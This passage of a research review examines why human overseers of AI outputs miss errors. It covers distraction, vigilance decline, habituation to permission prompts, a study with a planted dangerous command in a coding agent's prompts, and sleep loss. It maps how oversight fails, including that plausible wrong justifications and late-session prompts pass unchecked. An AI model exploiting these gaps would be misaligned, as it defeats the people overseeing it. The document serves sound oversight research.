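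An overseer at the end of a shift may lack the motivation to scrutinize an argument, and one with ten seconds to decide lacks the ability. The model implies that the quality of arguments matters less to these overseers, not that they are easier to persuade in general.

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Wells and Brock found that as distraction increased, weak arguments became more persuasive and strong ones less so. Students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees at their university, which contained either strong or weak arguments, while recording flashes on a screen. The flashes came more often for some students than for others. The researchers proposed that distraction interrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke, which are mostly objections when the arguments are weak and mostly favourable when they are strong.

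If a sound explanation works like a strong argument and a wrong justification like a weak one, distraction should make overseers accept more wrong outputs and reject more sound ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. If d′ falls from 2 to 1 while c stays at 0, the catch rate falls from 84% to 69% and the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 31%. The reassuring cues in premise 4 would make overseers more likely to accept both wrong and sound outputs. If the cues raise c to 0.5 while d′ stays at 1, the catch rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate returns to 16%, the same rates as the hypothetical Ben's. An unchanged false-alarm rate therefore doesn't rule out changes in both d′ and c, because their effects on it can cancel out.

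A wrong justification can still be a strong argument, and some of those in Wen and colleagues' experiment survived several minutes of scrutiny. A fallacy subtle enough to convince a careful reader works only if the reader follows the reasoning, which a depleted reader may fail to do. The tuition experiment suggests that distraction should make such an argument *less* persuasive. For the most sophisticated wrong justifications, premise 3 may therefore support the opposite conclusion.

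The size of the effects in this model is also unclear. Some of the biggest replications concern *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking. Under the model, people who score high on it should respond more to the quality of arguments. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the Many Labs 3 project tested this on 2,365 people. Strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones, but the difference did not reliably depend on need for cognition.

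Luttrell, Petty and Xu then obtained the predicted pattern with a revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that the pattern appeared again among 1,219 people in nine locations, but the effect was much smaller (f² = 0.025), accounting for about 2.4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. These studies compared people who like thinking with people who don't, without distracting anyone, so they are only indirect evidence about distraction.

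A direct test of premise 3 would keep the arguments fixed, vary a cue such as length or tone, and measure whether the cue sways people more when they make less effort. If the cue had the same effect on rested and depleted people, the premise would be false. In the mazes, long written directions won no more acceptance than a bare suggestion, which is a slight reason to doubt the premise. But a list of turns doesn't sound confident or learned, and Spillner and colleagues found that a written explanation made people much more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

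### Believing before doubting

Another line of research reaches a similar conclusion without relying on surface cues. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took up Baruch Spinoza's idea that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. René Descartes had held that people first consider an idea neutrally and then accept or reject it. Gilbert and his co-authors compare Spinoza's version of the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so that a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone labels it. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people should leave them believing falsehoods but should not make them doubt truths.

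In the first experiment, 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly taught them words of Hopi, a Native American language. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false statements when nothing had interrupted them and 35% when the tone had. For true statements, they were correct 55% of the time without the interruption and 58% with it. When students misidentified statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, so a habit of guessing "true" does not explain these results.

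The 35% comes from only about 70 answers, because each student saw just two interrupted false statements. The share of false statements that students remembered as true rose from 21% to 33%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

The follow-up study, *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), asked people to sentence criminals. Participants read two crime reports containing false statements, marked in red, that made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half of the readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, reports that undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look less serious, while distracted readers recommended nearly twice as long in the first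 case as in the second. In a further experiment, time pressure led people to use false information when they judged how much they liked a student. *Belief*, a philosophical defence of Spinoza's view, stresses that people go on to reason from what they accept under mental load.

Later experiments have had more mixed results. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the crime-report experiment twice in French. In the first, 74 students listened to the reports, with one voice reading the true statements and another the false ones, and half of the students counted forms of the verb *avoir* as a distraction. In the second, 43 students read coloured text, much as in the original. The false statements influenced judgments in both experiments, but distraction did not significantly increase that influence in either.

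The first of these null results is fairly convincing, because the experiment was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one. The second is less convincing, because the false statements shifted judgments more under distraction (1.35 standard deviations) than without it (1.00), and a group of 43 is too small to tell whether that difference is real. Distracted readers also responded correctly on only about 18% of the number trials, so some may have given up on the task. Even so, Pantazi and colleagues found that falsehoods affected the judgments of people who had their full attention available and a clear signal of what was false, which matters for rested overseers too.

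Background knowledge offers some protection against distraction. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the tone experiment with statements about the real world. On subjects where people had weak beliefs, the tone cut correct answers about false statements from 55% to 45%. Where they had strong beliefs, correct answers fell from 83% to 79%, which was not a significant drop. In a second experiment, participants weren't told which statements were false, which is closer to an overseer's position. They judged 82% correctly with or without the tone, but all of the statements were about subjects on which people held strong beliefs.

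*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, a conference poster by Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), reports a version of the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook falsehoods for truths more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and truths for falsehoods more often when they were implausible.

Distraction therefore probably does the most harm when a wrong justification is plausible and the overseer knows nothing that contradicts it. An agent's false claim that a folder holds only temporary files can easily meet both conditions. By contrast, a doctor would probably notice an anatomically absurd explanation even when busy.

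Gilbert's experiments also differ from oversight in an important way, because his participants learned from a label that a statement was false and only had to remember this, whereas overseers usually have to find the mistake themselves. The nearest equivalent in oversight is a warning that appears while the overseer is busy with something else.

### When surface cues are informative

The argument needs premise 4 because judging by surface cues is a bad strategy only if the cues are uninformative. Suppose a model sounds confident in 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An overseer who ignores the content and objects to every hesitant answer catches 60% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones. That is a d′ of about 1.5, higher than the experts' 1.1 in *EduPanel*. If the model also sounds confident in 90% of its wrong answers, the same overseer catches only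 10% of them and still rejects 10% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance.

A strong link between how an explanation sounds and whether it is right would therefore refute premise 4. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length supports the premise, but their success with reworded explanations suggests developers could make it less true.

### Acceptance without persuasion

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only where people tend to accept what they haven't checked. A developer who ignores a permission prompt leaves the agent waiting, which is a reason to click "approve". Elsewhere, refusing may be easier. In the invented case, approving every command unread leads to an average loss of 2% × 100 = 2 per command. If refusing a sound command means a loss of 5, refusing every command unread leads to an average loss of 4.9, so a reviewer too exhausted to check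 has good reason to approve. If the loss is only 1, the average falls to 0.98, and the same reviewer has good reason to refuse.

Worn-down people might also accept more wrong outputs for reasons unrelated to the explanations. To find out whether they are easier to *persuade*, researchers would have to compare how often rested and worn-down people accept the same wrong outputs, with and without an explanation. The table gives invented acceptance rates for such an experiment, with two possible results for the worn-down group.

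| Overseers | Accept wrong output with no explanation | Accept wrong output with a wrong justification | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Worn down, merely less careful | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Worn down, easier to persuade | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

Both tired groups accept more wrong outputs than the rested one, and from a study that always showed an explanation, researchers could not tell whether tired people had become less careful or easier to persuade. The distinction affects how much removing the explanation would help. In the less careful group, removing it lowers mistaken acceptance by ten points, the same as in rested people, and the 15 points that the long shift added remain. In the group that is easier to persuade, the long shift adds 30 points when there is an explanation, and removing the explanation eliminates half of that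 increase.

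## Loss of attention over a session of review

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force crews who watched airborne radar for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, even though the crews were thoroughly trained and had every reason to care. At the air force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and measured this decline, now called the vigilance decrement. His results are the oldest evidence that people check less well as a session goes on, but his task was quite unlike reading an AI's work.

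### The clock test

Mackworth had people watch a hand move in regular steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

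In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve.

The timing also depends heavily on the task. When observers watched three displays at once, one experimenter found that detection fell from the first signal onwards. Others had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout. The familiar half-hour figure therefore applies to people waiting for a brief, faint signal on a dull display, not to human attention in general.

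### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

An observer who catches fewer targets late in a watch may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them, or stopped looking. Psychologists have argued about this since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report targets, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that their sensitivity fell.

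In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile earlier findings by arguing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

Some of the measured falls in d′ may be an artefact of how it is calculated. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 3 throughout but becomes more reluctant to report a target, so that c rises from 1 to 1.5. The catch rate drops from 69% to 50%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a block with 100 non-targets, the observer will often make no false alarms at all, early or late. Researchers cannot calculate d′ from a rate of zero, so they commonly count zero false alarms as half of one, or 0.5%. The calculated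 d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the observer's ability has not changed. *Beyond detection rate* describes this floor effect as a major limitation of current research on vigilance.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek made the same objection in 2016 and tested it. Their participants had to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. The researchers compared responses to these lures with responses to the targets and found that the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini disputed their reasoning in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* (2017). Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured fall in sensitivity can be spurious, but think this doesn't justify concluding that real falls never happen.

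Lapses can also distort estimates of d′ and c. Suppose an overseer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 stops reading 30% of cases and simply approves them. The catch rate falls from 84% to 59% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 11%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 0.5, which suggest that the overseer has become less able to detect errors and more reluctant to flag them, although neither has changed in the cases the overseer reads.

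Researchers detect lapses by varying how obvious the targets are. People who adopt a stricter criterion mainly miss borderline targets, whereas people who aren't looking miss obvious ones too. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) reports evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in 99 young adults. But Klein and Feltmate report that when other researchers applied the method to a larger existing dataset, they found lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026) also reports more lapses and a changed criterion but no loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the criterion in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (2026).

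Recent evidence points more to reluctance and inattention than to a loss of ability. Overseers who have stopped paying attention haven't read the AI's explanation, so it can't have persuaded them, and they may approve a catastrophic action as readily as a subtly wrong one.

### Why attention fails, and what a break should do

According to the *depletion* account, monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. If so, attention should decline faster in more demanding tasks, as several experiments have found, and a break should help only if it is restful and long enough.

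According to *underload* theories, attention drifts to other thoughts because the task is boring and gives the mind too little to do. If so, almost any change should help, including extra work. In some experiments, people performed better with two tasks than with one, and they reported more stray thoughts as the session went on. According to a hybrid theory, the supply of mental resources stays constant, but people gradually lose control over how they use it, and a growing share goes to daydreaming.

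The *opportunity-cost* account treats the decline as closer to a decision, though not necessarily a conscious one. People keep weighing the value of the task against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. If so, higher stakes or more interesting material should restore performance without rest, and a dull break might help little.

All of these theories allow that breaks can help, so evidence that a break helped can't decide between them. We learn more from what people do during the break. Mackworth's telephone call was hardly a rest, and in another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Underload explains this more easily than a depleted supply, which would have to refill remarkably fast.

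Evidence on motivation is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance only briefly. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe newer experiments in which greater motivation and interest lessened the decline, but they conclude that no single theory accounts for it. Nobody can yet say whether the trouble for an overseer who has approved commands for an hour is boredom or depletion. Switching to a different demanding job should help if it is boredom, but may make things worse if it is depletion.

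### Rare errors and familiar prompts

Overseers can also miss errors because errors are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is known as the *prevalence effect*. This can happen without any decline in attention over time, so a reviewer who expects few errors could show the effect on the first case of the day.

Signal detection theory explains why this might even be sensible. For a reviewer who considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, the best criterion is

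c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2, this reviewer should catch 84% of errors if half of the cases are wrong, 32% if 5% are, and only about 10% if 1% are. The reviewer is equally alert and equally able in all three situations.

In a 1969 study that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total, and as their share rose, both correct reports and false alarms increased.

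A prevalence effect can also look like a vigilance decrement. People in experiments tend to overestimate at first how many targets will appear, and they report fewer as they learn the actual rate. A review of 30 published studies found strong support for the idea that this learning contributes a good deal to the decline in detection. A break wouldn't change what these people have learned, but information about their performance might. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, measured sensitivity fell much less over an 18-minute task when people received periodic feedback (an effect size of 0.40, against 1.09 without it). In live work, people can get feedback only if someone knows the right answers, which is one reason to plant test cases.

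*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It builds up with repetitions rather than minutes, and it can carry over to the next day, which is why the drift reported in *Habituation at the Gate* resembles it more than it resembles a vigilance decrement. A prompt that looks different should revive attention even in someone who has had no rest. (The separation isn't perfect, because Jane Mackworth proposed habituation as a cause of the vigilance decrement itself.)

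The usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) at least suggest habituation. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts it shows them but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Sixty-two percent of users have either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

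Anthropic infers that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because if 98% of the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve about 98% of them. Plans are different because people can reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

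### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that did this, and published the results in August 2026 to support a change to Claude Code. On most of its subscription plans, new sessions would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed without asking the user.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

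Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who met the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length.

Human review also added very little to the check. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Testers blocked 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, which suggests that some dangerous commands were hard for both to detect.

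The low overall catch rate is the most reliable result, because with so many testers, chance could have moved it by only about two percentage points either way. The decline within sessions gets more attention than it deserves, because it accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had performed at the early rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874.

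It is also uncertain whether any individual tester became less attentive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and only those with long sessions could see it after 50 prompts. Suppose four-fifths of testers are careful, block 20% of dangerous commands and finish before their fiftieth prompt. The rest click quickly, block 5% and continue for much longer. The early rate would be 17% and the late rate 5%, as Anthropic reports, even if nobody's attention faded. To rule this out, the vendor would have to take people who all complete, say, 80 prompts and place the dangerous one at random. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose its position, or how many testers the 5% is based on.

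Even if the decline is real, we can't tell whether testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just more reluctant to object, because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate. Ordinary users' 3% rejection rate can stand in for it. With an early catch rate of 17%, that gives a d′ (a measure of how well testers tell the two apart) of about 0.9. If testers still refused 3% of harmless prompts after the fiftieth, their d′ fell to about 0.2, and they could barely tell the difference. If they refused only 0.5%, their d′ was still 0.9, and they had only become more reluctant to object. A count of the harmless prompts they refused would settle this. The automated check's 89% catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

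The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they weren't protecting their own code and approving a bad command in a test environment does no harm. L in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero, and a tester who skipped the check may have been acting reasonably. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The experiment also can't show how much a wrong justification contributes, because it didn't vary the explanation. Since the command was clearly dangerous, testers who approved it most likely didn't read it or didn't take it in, rather than being persuaded by the justification.

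Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check and reports that users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so it had an interest in finding that human reviewers perform poorly. The company supports its case with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of AI agents, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through.

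### A million mammograms

The best evidence against a general decline comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers normally work through the mammograms in the same order, in batches of about 35 women, so if attention fades during a batch, both will be at their worst for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in which the second reader worked through the batch backwards.

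The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres, and software assigned each batch at random. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped for an increase of 0.05 percentage points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes an increase of that size.

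Reversing the order could fail for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at what individual readers did as they moved through a batch. The chance of finding a cancer was almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first. But the *recall rate*, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Late in the batch, readers were sending fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests.

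A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and many readers go through several batches without stopping. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, could therefore follow performance over as many as 200 women since the last break. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. By the 200th woman, recall had fallen from 4.7% to 3.2% and average reading time from 74 to 55 seconds, with no statistically significant change in cancer detection. The researchers concluded that accuracy improves with time on task and that readers should be free to work through long sessions.

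The data support this less firmly for long sessions than for short ones. The estimated odds ratio for detecting cancer was 0.998 for every five further women, which compounds over 200 women to roughly 8% lower odds of finding a cancer, with a confidence interval from about a fifth lower to 3% higher. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that the fall in recall would spare 28,400 women a false alarm in a programme that screens two million a year. In the same programme, the 8% would mean roughly a thousand cancers missed by one reader, though the second reader would find many of them and the true number could be zero.

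Norwegian data suggest that attention declines modestly over a session. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their estimates of the catch rate and false-alarm rate at four positions in a reading session, and the d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Position in session | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
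|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th woman | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th woman | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th woman | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th woman | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

Sensitivity hardly changes while the criterion rises steadily, as in the hypothetical case of Ana. The catch rates are overestimates, because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it. No one randomised the order of the women, and staff at some centres seem to have moved suspicious cases earlier, so the researchers left the first three positions out of their model.

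The Norwegian and English results are closer than the published conclusions suggest. The number of cancers that Norwegian readers found fell by about 10% between the 10th and the 200th woman, close to the English estimate of 8%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that a shift in threshold could explain both results. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of healthy women may lower a reader's expectation of cancer, so part of the decline would be a prevalence effect that builds up within the session.

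In England, breaks also unexpectedly made readers more likely to recall women for further tests, and most of the extra recalls were false alarms. Readers began by recalling about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, compared with 4.7% when any pause of 20 minutes or more counted as a break. If that holds for people who oversee AI, a break will lead them to reject more sound work as well as more mistakes, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how the harm of rejecting sound work compares with the benefit of catching mistakes.

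### Why experts may escape the decline

The difference between the clock test and the screening room may come from how long the signal stays visible and who sets the pace, and have little to do with expertise. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain in view. Readers also set their own pace and choose when to stop. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images found limited evidence of a decline at low and medium workloads, but a decline did develop when the workload was high.

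Stakes may also matter, since missing a cancer harms a patient and missing a clock jump doesn't harm anyone. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely produced by experiments that give people pointless monitoring tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because drivers of automated cars and military observers show similar declines in realistic conditions.

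Skill probably helps as well. Mammogram readers in England must examine images from at least 5,000 women a year, and experts can often sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second. In a 1981 laboratory experiment, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline, but those who still had to think about each case did. Screening readers also take an annual test and review the cancers that appeared between screenings, so they learn about at least some of their mistakes.

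Because the readers recall women on slight signs of cancer, they can also recall somewhat fewer and lose mostly false alarms. But if a developer who refuses only 3% of commands starts to refuse even fewer, most of the refusals lost will be of dangerous commands.

Like a mammogram, a permission prompt waits for an answer, which is the feature that most protects against loss of attention. On Broadbent's rule, detection shouldn't decline over a session of prompts, so if the decline in Anthropic's experiment is real, habituation or a learned expectation of safety is a better explanation than a classic vigilance decrement. But the prompt interrupts a developer who wants to get on with a different job and who seldom finds out that an approval was a mistake. The screening readers also worked without AI suggestions. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were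 right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, and nobody has tested whether their accuracy is lower still by the 200th case.

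## Sleep loss, long hours and repeated decisions

Even a well-rested person's attention can decline over an hour of review. Fatigue usually takes longer to build up, and people use the word for three conditions with different causes.

*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024) describes two processes through which sleep loss acts. The pressure to sleep rises with every hour awake, and the body clock makes people sleepiest in the early morning. An engineer who approves an agent's emergency fix at 4 a.m. may be affected by both. Long hours on duty, by contrast, can tire someone who slept well. *Decision fatigue* is supposed to come from making decisions. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier ones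 builds up.

A night shift can involve sleep loss, long hours and repeated decisions, so workplace studies rarely separate their effects. Experiments can separate them, and one of the few to combine sleep loss with wrong automated advice had a result that surprised the researchers.

### A wrong diagnosis at the end of the night

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. When a part such as a valve failed, an alarm came on and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid suggested a diagnosis and, for half of the students, also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. To check a diagnosis, students could click to open tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. They also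 had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

Every student did one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available in the middle three. It diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students therefore encountered the mistake during the day and 16 at night, all with equal experience of the aid. The researchers had told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

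By day, 7 of the 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis. At night, only 1 of 16 did.

The sleepy students caught the mistake because they checked more. Across both groups, students opened 97% of the relevant readings at night and 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair at night, compared with 19.6 by day. With the aid available, more than 98% of first repair orders were correct, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no difference between day and night. The night group therefore seems to have become better at telling wrong diagnoses from sound ones, rather than just more suspicious.

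Among the students who encountered the mistake during the day, the nine who caught it had opened every relevant reading. The seven who missed it had opened 61.5% of them on average, and had checked less and less as the session went on. Complacency led to automation bias in these seven even though they had slept.

The extra care had drawbacks. At night, students responded more slowly to the icon, slowed further as the session continued, and rated the work as more effortful. When the researchers withdrew the aid for the last block, students who had used the more automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day. An overseer might therefore cope with a night's work alongside an AI but struggle if the AI became unavailable towards morning.

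The 7-to-1 result is based on a single mistake per student. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, but if one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the p-value would have been 0.11. The measurements of checking are more reliable because they compare each of the 32 students with themselves over many faults.

Even so, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the simple view, found in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, that people are least likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift. It also contradicts the premise that fatigue reduces effort. Reichenbach and colleagues explain the result with the theory of *compensatory control*, which holds that people who feel impaired put more effort into the task they consider most important and let their performance on less important ones decline.

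A study of trained operators also found no sign that sleep loss makes people accept more wrong advice. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar scans of the sea floor for threats. An automated aid circled possible targets, some of them wrongly. The operators accepted 26.8% of the wrong circles when alert, 21.2% soon after midnight and 23.1% at seven the next morning. Smith and colleagues describe these rates as unchanged, although their statistical test was inconclusive about whether they changed. The operators were always most fatigued in the last sessions, so practice may have hidden some harm from fatigue.

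By morning, the operators' trust in the aid had fallen from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. They had also become more confident about objects they had wrongly called threats. This could be a problem where a reviewer's stated confidence determines whether anyone else looks at the case.

### When extra care runs out

The students in the life-support simulation had spare capacity, because they dealt with about one fault every seven minutes and could neglect the icon without endangering the imaginary crew. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that people may check more when sleepy only if their overall workload is fairly low. An overseer whose other tasks matter as much as checking the AI cannot safely neglect them to check more.

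The students were also only mildly impaired. Their reaction times on a simple test averaged 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, a slowdown of about 5%. Krizan and Curran write that people cope fairly well with mild fatigue when they can choose how to do a task, but that their performance inevitably declines after significant sleep loss or when they have little control over the work. They add that people don't fully notice how impaired they are, which weakens any defence that depends on people noticing their own impairment.

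Reichenbach and colleagues cite evidence that people take fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. Longer sleep loss may reverse this caution. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* describes a gambling experiment in which people who had been awake for 49 hours had trouble giving up short-term rewards for long-term ones.

Sleep loss may also make it difficult for people to adapt to the unexpected, Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*. In an experiment at Washington State University, 13 of 26 adults went 62 hours without sleep, according to *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. A sleep-deprived overseer might keep trusting an AI that had been reliable all week and had just started to fail. The students in the simulation faced such a change and nearly all coped, but they had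 been awake for about a third as long as the sleep-deprived adults in the Washington State experiment.

Participants in these experiments also did not work several nights in a row. One paid night in a laboratory is a novelty, and people may not stay as careful through a week of night shifts.

### Advice that nobody can check

Sleep loss made people rely more on advice in an experiment where they had nothing to check it against. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, randomly assigned 96 students to a normal night's sleep or 24 hours without sleep. The students estimated the distances by air between 30 pairs of European cities, saw an adviser's estimate for each pair, and then gave a final answer. They knew how each of their two advisers had ranked for accuracy among 100 people. One ranked 7th, with estimates off by 16% on average, and the other ranked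 52nd, with estimates off by 55%.

| | Weight given to the 7th-ranked adviser | Weight given to the 52nd-ranked adviser | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 47% | 22% | 34% |
| Sleep-deprived | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| Effect size (d) | 0.32 (not significant) | 0.78 | |

Everyone gave the more competent adviser more weight, but sleep loss mostly increased the weight that students gave to the mediocre one. The gap in weight between the two advisers shrank from 25 points to 19. Häusser and colleagues don't think the sleepy students confused the advisers, because the screen named the source of each estimate.

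The sleep-deprived students weren't necessarily wrong to give the mediocre adviser more weight. Their own first estimates were off by 52% on average, so the adviser was about as accurate as they were. They gave the advice a weight of 34%, which is still less than the 50% or so that is roughly rational for independent advice of similar quality.

Häusser and colleagues also ignored the direction of each change when they measured advice taking, so a student who moved *away* from the advice still counted as having used it. Tired students would have scored higher if they had merely revised their answers more erratically. The accuracy results reduce this concern a little for the good adviser. Sleep-deprived students cut their error by 27 percentage points and rested students by 20, and their final answers were about equally accurate, which erratic changes wouldn't produce. With the mediocre adviser,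 sleep-deprived students improved by only 5 points and rested students by 8, a difference that was not significant. The effect on advice taking was largest with the mediocre adviser, so the largest effect is also the most open to doubt.

Sleepy people followed wrong advice less in the life-support simulation but gave advice more weight in the distance task. Both results would make sense if people who have lost sleep trust their own judgment less and rely on something else, perhaps instrument readings if they can open them, or an adviser if they can't. If so, a sleepy developer who can open the script may be less likely to be misled than one who sees only the agent's description of it. This is a conjecture, because the experiments differed in many other ways, and Häusser and colleagues did not measure confidence. Researchers could test this by giving sleep-deprived people the same wrong advice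 with and without a way to check it.

### False admissions and false memories

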